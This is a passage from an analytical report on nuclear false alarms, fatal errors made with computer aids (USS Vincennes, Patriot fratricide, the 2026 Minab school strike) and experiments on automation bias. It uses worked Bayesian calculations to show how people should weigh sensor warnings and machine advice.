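The next failure was in the equipment that carried NORAD's conclusions to the other posts. NORAD tested the lines by continuously sending a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The alarm of 3 June lasted half an hour. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes the sequence of events. A NORAD talking paper, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, supplies most of the later times.

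| Minutes from start | On the displays | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC calls NORAD, which sees no launches |
| 2 | | SAC sends crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| Soon after | SAC's display clears | Crews stop engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon, soon after: 220 land-based missiles, all "already impacted" | Missile display conference |
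| 24 | | Threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | | Conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

The Pentagon's duty officers could check the claim that 220 missiles had already landed against the fact that they were unharmed. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the posts' displays showed different attacks. NORAD could not see the fault because its own display got its data by another route and it could not view what it sent to others.

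It is therefore odd that the alarm moved up to a threat assessment conference ten minutes after the first call. The senators explain that the Pentagon's duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening the conference also authorised major precautions, and as a result the Pacific airborne command post took off. NORAD's paper puts the take-off a few minutes before the formal finding of no threat, while the senators put it afterwards. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on adds that the president's airborne command post had taxied into position before a watch officer told it to hold.

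To find the fault, NORAD restored its 3 June configuration and installed software meant to catch the error. The software failed to catch it immediately when it recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC started its engines again within about two minutes, although it had seen the same kind of false attack three days earlier. The missile display conference lasted about two minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

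The chip does not explain all the false numbers, because putting a 2 in place of a zero would not produce the 6 that the Pentagon saw or the 9,000 that appeared at the alternate centre on 28 May. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again, although outside engineers still blamed it.

Besides dealing with the chip, NORAD stopped sending messages that imitated attack reports to test its lines, installed a display of what it was transmitting, and kept a voice line open between the posts. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The exact rules are still blacked out in the version of the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) released in January 2025.

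### What a second kind of sensor adds

The senators call the combination of satellites and radars "dual phenomenology" because the satellites detect heat and the radars detect solid objects. A forest fire might register as a missile on an infrared satellite but would not on a radar.

Suppose the chance that an attack begins on a given day is 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 270 over a year. There were four false threat assessment conferences in 547 days, or one every 137 days on average. If a real attack would certainly have led to a conference, then a conference multiplies the odds of an attack by 137, from 1:100,000 to about 1:730, or 0.14 per cent. With the invented losses above, that probability is just high enough to justify starting the engines.

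Now let a radar of a separate kind report. Suppose it would show the missiles in 95 per cent of real attacks, and would falsely show some in 1 of every 1,000 false alarms. If it shows them,

odds of attack = 1/730 × 0.95/0.001 ≈ 1.3, or a probability of 57 per cent.

If it shows nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 15,000 and the crews can stand down. In this example, warnings from two independent sensors would justify launching the command post, but the probability would still be far below the 95 per cent needed for retaliation. Passing that threshold would require a warning from a third sensor of the same quality.

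The result changes completely if the two reports can share a fault. Two of the four conferences, those of November 1979 and June 1980, came from false data rather than from objects in the sky. Suppose that half of all false alarms arise in a computer that feeds both displays, so that the second always repeats the error of the first. The chance of a false confirmation is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.5,

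and the confirmation multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The probability of an attack is 0.26 per cent, not 57. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred came from the shared computer, the probability would be about 11 per cent. A staff can therefore buy excellent sensors and lose most of their value in the wiring.

On 3 June 1980, SAC received a false report of submarine-launched missiles, then a false report of land-based missiles that appeared to come from the early-warning radars. An officer could easily have counted these as two sources, but both reports came from the same failing equipment. In November 1979, the displays at several command posts agreed because one computer fed them all. Each time, officers could determine whether the attack was real because they had direct lines from the satellites and from the radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles. The radars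 that watched for land-based missiles had no direct line to SAC or the Pentagon, so their data reached those posts only through NORAD.

By 1985 the rule was that "no significant action" would follow until a source other than satellites had confirmed a launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). There was an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source, and a display of 1,400 missiles might have qualified.

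### 26 September 1983: five missiles

On 26 September 1983, while Soviet intelligence was collecting signs of an American attack through RYAN, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the warning false, apparently because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. No public log like NORAD's shows how long he took, what other sensors he consulted or what precautions Soviet forces took in the meantime.

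Petrov's argument is sound within limits. If only 1 in 1,000 real first strikes would appear as so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would, then detecting just five missiles cuts the odds of a first strike 500-fold. The argument needs no second sensor, only an assumption about what a sensible enemy would do.

But such a check catches only implausible errors, and the 1,400 missiles of the November exercise would have passed it. It also does little to rule out an accidental or unauthorised launch, which might well involve a handful of missiles. Massive retaliation would be a terrible response to either a false alarm or a launch of that kind, and a hotline call would be a good one, so the best reason for Petrov's restraint may be that he did not need to know which explanation was right.

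Petrov was not the only safeguard, since Miles found that the General Staff readily accepted that the warning was false. The common claim that one man prevented a nuclear war that night assumes that Petrov's superiors would have believed the satellites if he had.

### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. They thought that people had corrected the machinery's error and that starting the bombers' engines was prudent. Brown was similarly confident in the human safeguards, but he told Carter in June that he considered the computer problem "very serious" and that it had further weakened his confidence in the system.

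Much of this is right. The system was deliberately designed with direct lines to the sensors, which gave officers reason to doubt the warnings within a minute or two in both American cases, without anyone having to act heroically. Even after crews had started their engines, several more decisions were needed before an attack.

The clean record, though, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because it covers only seven known threat assessment conferences, three in early 1978 and four in the next period counted. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 48 per cent chance of getting through all seven without one. The true risk was surely far lower, but the reason to think so is the system's design rather than its record.

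Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, in criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, points to circumstances that could have made the same errors more dangerous, such as a simultaneous Soviet missile test. There were 147 possibly threatening detections in 547 days, so the chance of one in any given half-hour was about 1 in 180. NORAD told the senators that its equipment produced false data two or three times a year. Even if each episode lasted half an hour, a rough estimate is that one would coincide with a suspicious detection only about once in 70 years. But in a crisis, Soviet forces would be more active and officers more inclined to believe the display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits some of the scepticism in 1979 to the low tension of the time, which is the part of the outcome that looks most like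 luck.

Sagan also objects that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the organisation. Findings by Congress's auditors support him. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed the problems to poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the task, and in 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring. SAC's response on 6 June also supports his view, because its officers had strong reason to doubt the warning but were under orders to start the engines anyway.

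Both sides of this argument mostly concern a mistaken American launch, but the alarms also raised the question of how Moscow interpreted American precautions. After the November alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the American reply called the complaint inaccurate and unacceptable. When journalists later asked whether American alerts could set off Soviet ones in a chain reaction, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

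Neither Brown nor the senators mention any message to Moscow while the crews sat in their aircraft. A short message saying that a computer had failed and that the crews had started their engines as a precaution would have been somewhat embarrassing. It might also have made the Soviet leaders doubt the reliability of the American system, but they read about the failure in the newspapers within days anyway.

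### A probability on the screen

NORAD's confidence levels already gave its users something like a probability. In October 1979 Odom joined the conference about the falling rocket body and heard NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the last four or five minutes. He called it chilling in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). A few weeks earlier, another radar had accurately reported a track with high confidence, but the object was a piece of space debris. High confidence in a track therefore did not mean high confidence that an attack was under way. In October, the lack of a report from a second radar and the passing of the predicted impact time persuaded the duty officer that there was no attack.

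A number might have helped if it had given the probability of an attack, taking the base rate into account. SAC's duty officer could have seen a probability of 0.14 per cent instead of a count of 200 missiles, and the probability would then have fallen as the radars detected no missiles. Commanders could have agreed in advance which precautions each level justified, so that nobody needed to convene senior officers and launch an aircraft before announcing that there was no attack.

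A program that took its data from NORAD's computer in November 1979 would have calculated a probability from 1,400 missiles that did not exist. Unless its designers had allowed for test data in the live system, it would have shown a false figure close to 100 per cent, which would have been more persuasive than the raw display. The designers would have had little basis for that allowance, since NORAD could not reproduce the failure even afterwards. A safer display would keep the direct sensor readings beside the probability and mark which readings had passed through the same equipment.

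In July 1980 Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, wanted the White House to study the chances of accidental nuclear war. Odom argued against it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980), writing that the Pentagon had already done a large study of the false alerts and that another would attract "mathematicians, scientists, and quacks". In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he preferred to make the command system able to survive an attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having to do so in the five or ten minutes that NORAD provided. In the tree above, that would reduce the loss from waiting. If that loss fell from 5 to 1, the threshold for retaliating on warning would rise from 95 to 99 per cent, and a false alarm would have to be far more convincing to set off a retaliatory strike.

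## Fatal errors with computer aids: the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and Minab

In June 1980 American officers checked the false missile counts on their screens against the sensors and stood down. Three later errors killed people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. Automation bias, or misplaced trust in machines, is the right diagnosis only if people followed a machine that was wrong or that failed to alert them when it should have. Commentators often cite all three errors as examples of it.

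### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and shows them on screens in the ship's command centre. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the plane, and all 290 people aboard died.

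The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes. The airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor from take-off until the missiles hit, but several members of the ship's crew remembered its flight differently.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | What a crew member remembered |
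|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, followed by a descent |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | Hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The error began with a transponder signal, the coded reply an aircraft sends when challenged by radar. Aegis recorded only a civilian code for the airliner, but one operator, using a separate device, saw a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The device picked up replies within a range window that he had to move by hand, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators think a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably sent the reply, and that unusual air conditions over the water carried its signal to the ship.

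The reading was probably genuine but belonged to another aircraft. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" next to the airliner's symbol on the large screens. From then on, the display showed one man's mistake in the same form as the radar data, which is the closest the case comes to automation bias. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the entry formed "a positive, authoritative identification".

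A second challenge could have undone the damage. Suppose the crew had started with a 20 per cent chance that the aircraft was a fighter, that a fighter would show the military code 80 per cent of the time, and that a stray signal would attach itself to an airliner 10 per cent of the time. Then

odds of a fighter = 1/4 × 0.8/0.1 = 2, or a probability of 67 per cent.

If a fighter that had just shown the code would fail to repeat it only one time in ten, and an airliner would show no such code nine times in ten, a second challenge that brings back only a civilian code gives

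odds of a fighter = 2 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.22, or a probability of 18 per cent.

One crew member challenged the aircraft again and got only a civilian code, but the crew left its label unchanged. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that an attacker might use a civilian code as camouflage. An attacker could do that, but this one would have had to reveal itself first and then switch to a civilian code.

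The starting figure of 20 per cent is debatable too. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were airliners. An officer who took his base rate from those challenges would have expected a fighter. But ships mostly challenge aircraft they already suspect, and that day's schedule listed ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, which made the schedule less useful.

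### The descent that never happened

When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the crewman who passed track data to the officers began to report that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, was watching the gunboats and relied on his air warfare adviser. The adviser passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. He later said that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers had a minute or less to decide once the plane came within ten miles.

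The system showed the correct altitude, but the officers trusted a colleague instead, so automation bias does not explain the altitude error. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the system as his only source.

Nobody has fully explained the false reports. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a scenario unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. The ship had also just turned violently to keep its one working gun on the boats, throwing books and equipment onto the floor.

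Fogarty also suggests that the crewman may have called out only the distance, which was decreasing, and that his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. Several men remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which was a real altitude reading, but it came 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling.

The ship also reported a speed of 445 knots, although the airliner never went much above 385. The higher figure may have come from another aircraft. The airliner's track number had changed during its flight, and the tapes show that about two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly called up the old number, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The investigators found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's final number, but that does not rule out somebody looking up the old one.

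The display design made all of these errors easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. An officer had to read it from a small console and could tell whether a plane was climbing only by remembering the previous figure. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

He nevertheless doubted that the false altitude had changed the outcome, because a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report might have been "pivotal". Their disagreement is about the action threshold, the probability of an attack above which the captain should fire. If an attack would kill 40 sailors and all lives count equally, firing on a plane that may be an airliner with 290 people aboard has the lower expected loss only when the chance of an attack is above 290/(290 + 40), or 88 per cent. If an attack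 would kill 290 sailors, the threshold is 50 per cent. At thresholds like these, the captain could easily have held fire if he had known that the plane was climbing. Crowe, however, wrote that a captain had to treat any possibly hostile aircraft as he would an F-14. Under that rule the threshold is so low that hardly any evidence from a display could have stopped the launch.

Some people on the scene read the evidence correctly. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and said that the plane might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, the captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course, its lack of radar emissions and past experience, though his ship, unlike the Vincennes, was not exchanging fire with gunboats. Two of his men recalled recognising a pilgrim flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not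 remember hearing it.

The crew did try the simple precaution of calling the aircraft by radio. The ship sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, which the pilot, busy with take-off and two control centres, was probably not monitoring. Even if he had been, the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Fogarty proposed that future warnings include the transponder code, which a pilot would recognise as his own. A radio warning is worth much less than it looks on a decision tree if the recipient cannot tell that it is meant for them.

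The investigation was limited because the tapes did not record what Rogers, his adviser and his tactical action officer had called up on their displays. The American military was also investigating itself, and it found no negligence and assigned part of the blame to Iran. The investigation's account of the altitude is still convincing because it contradicts the crew's testimony and witnesses on the Sides support it.

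The error persisted after the engagement. The American task force first reported a confirmed kill of an F-14. More than seven hours after the shooting, it still reported a "probable" one, while noting that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its usual corridor. Until analysts sent their first results from the tapes on 8 July, any explanation to Tehran would have rested on false details, although the correct ones had been on the ship from the start.

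### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system. According to MIT Technology Review, its software classifies the objects its radar detects and shows them as icons on a screen. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes, and in semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software had classified one, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radars) and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, according to the US Army, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery without hurting anyone.

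This time the machine was wrong and people accepted its output. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to examine each track. But in 30 days the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With up to 62 Patriot units in operation, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two mistakes.

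It was reasonable, at least on average, for an operator to trust the icons. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which fits two aircraft and nine missiles, so the software was right 82 per cent of the time when a battery fired. If an incoming ballistic missile would kill 50 people and a mistaken launch would kill an aircrew of two, firing is the better choice when the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 2/52, or about 4 per cent.

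But the average combines two labels with very different records. All nine real missiles were ballistic, so the software was right nine times and wrong once when it applied that label. It applied the anti-radiation missile label once and was wrong. One case proves little by itself, but when many friendly aircraft are flying and the enemy rarely uses a weapon, most sightings of that weapon will be false. The screen showed the operator the label but not the base rate he needed to judge it.

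The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado, which reported in 2004, reached much the same view. It found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on weapons from around the world, when they should have been based on those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to recognise generic threats, react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. The board thought if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

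The Tornado case therefore looks like a commission error, although the crew had little with which to check the label. They challenged the aircraft to identify itself, but it did not answer, probably because its transponder had failed. The Defense Science Board found that the military identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Silence is strong evidence of an enemy if one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to answer, but weak evidence if one in five does, and an operator who has practised only with working transponders will not know which rate applies. The Board described a Patriot battery on the battlefield as potentially "very much alone", and this one had poor communications, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else.

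The crew's misplaced trust in the label can fairly be called automation bias, but they trusted the software because the Army had taught them to, not because they were lazy or gullible. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied" as a result.

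The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. The software and training matter more than the involvement, because in the Tornado case a person already had to decide whether to fire after the system labeled the aircraft. A second person with the same icon, silent transponder and minute to decide would probably have fired too. The Board also wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would help even when the operator and the software are both wrong.

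### Minab, 28 February 2026

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school came on the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Hürriyet Daily News reported more than 165 dead, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, more than 170.

There is good evidence that an American missile hit the school. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, although the administration had not directly accepted blame. Israel denies any role, and two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target with their forces. Nobody seriously disputes that American forces in the campaign used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and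 command platform from the software company Palantir. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The cause of the error is much less certain, because the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026. The public has only what unnamed officials have told reporters. Most of these accounts agree that the intelligence was old. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) discusses a preliminary finding that the targeting data were out of date. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says that the site had changed but the military had not updated its record of it. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame for the mistaken targeting.

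Other accounts explain why nobody corrected the record. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, describes an intelligence analyst who noticed changes at the site years earlier and wrote a note that others missed, partly because the military's systems did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Both accounts can be true, but they call for different remedies. Better software might have found the analyst's note, but it would have done little to stop officers from ignoring warnings they had already received.

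The role of AI is the most disputed point. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline overstates this finding. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. It adds that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab was a fixed site the military already knew about. On that account, the school could have been on the target list without any AI.

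Reports also differ about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check the claim while the findings are secret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Automation bias can still affect a decision made by a human.

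Even if the software only copied an old record, it could have contributed by speeding up targeting. Suppose 1 target record in 200 is dangerously out of date and a careful review catches 80 per cent of these. A list of 1,000 targets then contains five bad records, and one gets through. If reviewers have so little time that they catch only 20 per cent, four get through. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, who had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot two decades earlier, said that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

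To establish automation bias at Minab, investigators would have to find out who or what put the school's site on the list, whether the screen showed the age of the record, and what else the reviewer could see. They would also have to show that the reviewer would have checked the same entry more carefully on paper. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that military leaders had not ordered the standard intelligence review by mid-July. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the same week that members of Congress wanted the findings released. So far, the diagnosis of "outdated intelligence" is well supported, while "over-reliance on AI" is plausible but rests on leaks.

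### When people and machines disagree

The officers on the Vincennes disregarded correct computer output, while the Patriot operators acted on output that was wrong. Encouraging officers to be more sceptical of their screens might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner and might have made errors like the one on the Vincennes more likely. Encouraging more trust would have had the opposite effects. The cause at Minab is still disputed, so that case supports neither remedy.

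A warning tool therefore has to guard against both errors, and the best time to do so is when the person and the machine disagree. Suppose a display is wrong about whether an aircraft is climbing once in 100 times, and a frightened crewman once in five, with independent errors and no reason beforehand to expect either answer. When they contradict each other, the display is right with probability

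(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.198/0.206 ≈ 96 per cent.

If the error rates are reversed, the crewman is right 96 per cent of the time. As the two Patriot labels show, an officer cannot know which case applies without a record of how accurate each source has been on this kind of question. But he can notice that the two contradict each other. On the Vincennes, nobody from the crewman to the captain noticed, although a glance at a console would have been enough.

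The same applies to warnings of unintended escalation, which are harder to check because a console cannot display a government's intentions. If a tool rates the danger as low while an embassy reports that the other side is frightened, the staff should see both judgements and the date of the evidence behind each.

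## Experiments on automation bias and on how officials read probabilities

Experimenters can decide in advance when a machine will be wrong, give it to only some participants, and count the errors, whereas investigators of a real disaster have to reconstruct what people saw and believed. Many of these experiments used students or members of the public. Several published since 2025 tested cadets, serving personnel or security officials, and these deserve the most weight here.

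### Missed events and false prompts in a flight simulator

In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong prompt at six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Skitka's report for NASA gives the average number of correct responses, and the unaided students' figure for the events with false prompts can be calculated by subtraction.

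| Events | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid gave a false prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, the aided students followed almost four of the six false prompts, although a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed each one. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the students' average estimate of the aid's reliability was only about 82 per cent, when it was really 94.

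The aid still reduced errors overall, preventing about 11 ordinary errors per student and adding about 6 at the events where it failed. It was therefore worth having unless an error at those events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That might well be true in a watch centre, because a crisis that a tool fails to flag is likely to be unfamiliar.

The students might have followed false prompts because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the aid anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. To separate the two, Skitka gave 70 other students a written emergency in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities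 for the computer and the gauges. On average they favoured neither source and followed whichever was more reliable, though some individuals consistently favoured one. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly failed to check the gauges.

Undergraduates earning course credit are a poor stand-in for commanders, but professionals make some of the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-type automation failures on pilots trained in computerised cockpits and found that they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, much as the crew of the Vincennes remembered a descent.

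### Aircraft recognition by the public and by cadets

The experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* had about 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn showed them pictures of aircraft and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

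Reliance on AI advice rose and then fell as knowledge of AI increased. The estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those who got them all right.

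Switching was sometimes right, since half of the kinds of advice were correct. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly during practice. When advice led them to change an answer, those who knew most about AI were right to change it nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with only about half the time for those who knew little.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in about 8 per cent of cases and the civilians in about 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, views of AI and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested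 adviser as for an untested one, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which should give about 519 trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

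The finding on wrong advice is better supported, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, by which time most people had had more contact with AI. They were also future lieutenants, and the test had them look at pictures with no lives at stake.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of the recent experiments on military personnel, tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a close replica of an AI system used to select targets. In contrast to the simulator study, the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*.

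An officer who distrusts machines when the stakes are high might reject a recommendation to strike, which is somewhat reassuring, but might also ignore a recommendation to pause. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges on AI in strategic decisions and found that their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Those were stated attitudes, though, and Skitka's students also claimed to trust their aid less than they should have.

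The difference between the students and the military participants may come from the task as much as from the people. The students had to manage a joystick while an aid handled the monitoring, whereas the cadets judged one picture at a time and gave their own answer before getting advice. A watch officer on a busy night is closer to the students' situation. The advice in the aircraft experiments was only a label, so those experiments cannot show how an officer would respond to fluent arguments generated by a language model in support of its recommendation.

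### Numbers, words and overconfidence

Intelligence services usually express probabilities in words such as "likely", partly because they fear that numbers would look more scientific than they are. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security professionals, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel. They read about a proposed action, such as a raid to rescue hostages, with its chances given in either words or percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting to gather more information.

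Among 199 participants who all read the same hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.3 when probabilities were given in words and 4.5 when they were given in numbers. Support for waiting was higher with numbers, at 4.1 compared with 3.1. The other 208 participants read several scenarios, and numbers made no clear difference to their support for action overall, though they lowered it by 0.9 points in the hostage scenario. The effect is therefore fairly well established for that scenario but doubtful for others. Neither group showed the rush to act that critics of numbers had feared.

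The paper leaves the reason open, but one possibility is simple arithmetic. In the worded version of that scenario, it is "likely" that the hostages are at the site and "very likely" that soldiers can rescue them if they are. This sounds promising. The other version gives 65 and 80 per cent, which anyone can multiply:

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52.

An adviser might warn that a raid has little better than an even chance of success, and that if it fails the captors will almost certainly kill the hostages. Officials can't calculate the combined risk from this wording, because they can't multiply "likely" by "very likely".

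Every action proposed in the experiment was some kind of intervention. If numbers make officials warier of any proposal, they might also reduce support for a hotline call, but the experiment did not test this.

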